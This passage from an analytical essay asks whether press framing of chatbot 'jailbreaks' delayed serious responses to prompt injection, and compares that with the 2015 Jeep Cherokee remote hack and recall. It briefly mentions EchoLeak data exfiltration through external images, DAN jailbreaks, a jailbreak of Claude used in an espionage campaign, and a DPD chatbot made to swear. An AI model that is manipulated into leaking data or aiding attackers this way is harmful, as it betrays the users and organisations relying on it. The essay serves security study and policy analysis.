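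Confusion also does not explain the decision that shocked Willison most. ChatGPT could display images from outside servers, the kind of route that EchoLeak later used. Google had restricted such images in its Bard chatbot and closed a loophole when a researcher found one. According to Willison, OpenAI had heard several requests to do the same and answered that it did not see an issue. OpenAI could have closed that route without a research breakthrough. Willison did not say why it refused, and nothing in his account connects the refusal to jailbreaks.

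The framing may have more clearly harmed how companies handled jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI's 2023 bounty rules described jailbreaks in terms that suited DAN, but by late 2025 a jailbreak had helped spies break into real organisations, and xAI had sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report of a dangerous one. Companies had classed jailbreaks as harmless embarrassments and were slow to reclassify the dangerous ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint implies this view, though they blame the companies' reporting rules and do not mention press coverage.

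Google's bounty rules had separated jailbreaks from attacks on other people by October 2023, so a competent security team could avoid being misled by the framing. It probably did mislead people with less experience, such as developers adding a chatbot to a product for the first time, but nobody has surveyed them.

### The argument that it mattered little

People may simply pay attention to a technology when they use it, lose money through it or can use it in a political fight. On this view, the stories about DAN entertained a public that had no agents to protect, and security managers turned to agents when their own companies began to install them. Gruss of Aim Security implied this in 2025 when he said that most organisations were only experimenting. The World Economic Forum figures also fit this view. The share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% to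 64% in a year when such tools were spreading through offices.

Politics explains much of what governments did. Officials restricted DeepSeek mainly because of where its data went. At the hearing on the espionage campaign, members of Congress spent more time on China and computer chips than on how the attackers had deceived Claude. The jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the export controls, but the NSA had reportedly been pushing for such controls before the model came out.

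Willison partly shares this view. He told RedMonk that he did not expect people to take prompt injection seriously until "a sort of headline grabbing attack", and he was still saying so to The Economist almost two years later. His two positions are compatible, because confusion could delay people trying to prepare while most others wait for a disaster whatever the problem is called.

However, losses are neither necessary nor sufficient to make organisations act. The delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot in January 2024 after customers found that they could make it swear (The Economist, quoted in Willison 2025). The text was embarrassing, but DPD lost no data. By contrast, the security company Lakera found that 15% of the organisations it surveyed had suffered an incident involving generative AI in the past year, but its *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025)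 says that incidents raised concern and "do not reliably translate into greater preparedness". Lakera sells protection against such incidents, so it benefits from describing its potential customers as unprepared.

Wider use can also make people less careful. In December, Willison (2025) recommended Rehberger's essay on the normalization of deviance. Willison had been asking himself "is anyone going to care" unless there is a costly and widely reported attack. Rehberger described companies that drop human checks on their agents because "it worked last time". An office that has used an email assistant for a year without trouble has more to lose than it did at the start, but its experience has also been reassuring. If Rehberger is right, attention to security may fall for years as deployment grows, then jump after an accident.

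The NCSC's bank example is the clearest evidence that publicity made a difference. The agency published it in August 2023, before agents were common and before anyone was known to have lost money. David C, who wrote it, had no incident to react to, so he opened with what people had made chatbots say.

### The Jeep in the ditch

A car-hacking demonstration illustrates what can happen when researchers show people the consequence of a flaw. On 21 July 2015, *Wired* published Andy Greenberg's account of driving a Jeep Cherokee on a highway in St. Louis while two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, controlled it over the internet from Miller's home. The air vents began blasting cold air. GBH's *NHTSA Investigating Chrysler Recall* (2015) recounts that the radio then switched to loud hip-hop and the wipers sprayed fluid over the windscreen. The researchers cut the transmission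 and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

Two days later Fiat Chrysler agreed to recall 1.4 million vehicles. Claims Journal (2015) called it the first recall prompted by cybersecurity concerns. On the day the story came out, two senators introduced a bill to set security rules for cars.

The company had known about the flaw for 18 months. Its own chronology, FCA US (2015), says a contractor's test in January 2014 found a communications port in the radio that accepted commands from anyone. The company fixed new cars from July 2014 but did not release an update for older ones until 16 July 2015. By then, according to Claims Journal, the researchers had told the company they were going public.

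The company had a repair available five days before the story about Greenberg's drive appeared, so the story did not produce the fix, although the prospect of publicity probably hurried it. The public demonstration did change the repair's legal status. The company had planned to send owners a letter offering the software, but on 21 July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, asked it to conduct a formal safety recall instead. The company complied while denying that the flaw was a defect under the law.

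No criminal attack had hurt anyone, and the regulator's form, NHTSA (2015), lists no complaints, crashes, injuries or deaths. It lists one item under "Other", the researchers' demonstration. This is strong evidence that people sometimes act before losses occur, if they can imagine being the driver.

Several other things helped. NHTSA already had the authority to press for a recall, while none of the official steps on indirect prompt injection was binding. The repair was also well understood, whereas no one knows how to make a language model reliably ignore a stranger's instructions. The mobile network could even block the open port remotely, without the owners doing anything. The senators had published a report on weak car security the year before, so they had already taken up the issue when the story appeared.

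The attack on Greenberg was also obvious to him and his readers, whereas a company whose data was stolen through EchoLeak would have seen at most a broken image in a chat window. Aim Security did describe EchoLeak in terms of its consequence, and journalists did the same, but they had no frightened driver to write about, and Microsoft had already fixed the product.

The Jeep demonstration was a better attack than the researchers' previous ones, as well as a better story. In Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, Miller said the big difference from their earlier work was that they could now attack remotely. That gave regulators good reason to worry more, however Wired presented it. Likewise, EchoLeak was more dangerous than DAN, as well as easier to describe in terms of harm.

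Vivid consequences can also distract people. The day after the story appeared, Hackett (2015) warned in *Wired Jeep hack*, published in Fortune, against letting "stunt storytelling eclipse the message". Seeing a reporter lose control of his car could lead people to argue about the stunt instead of the open port. But the Jeep's makers and regulator could still find and close that port during the argument.
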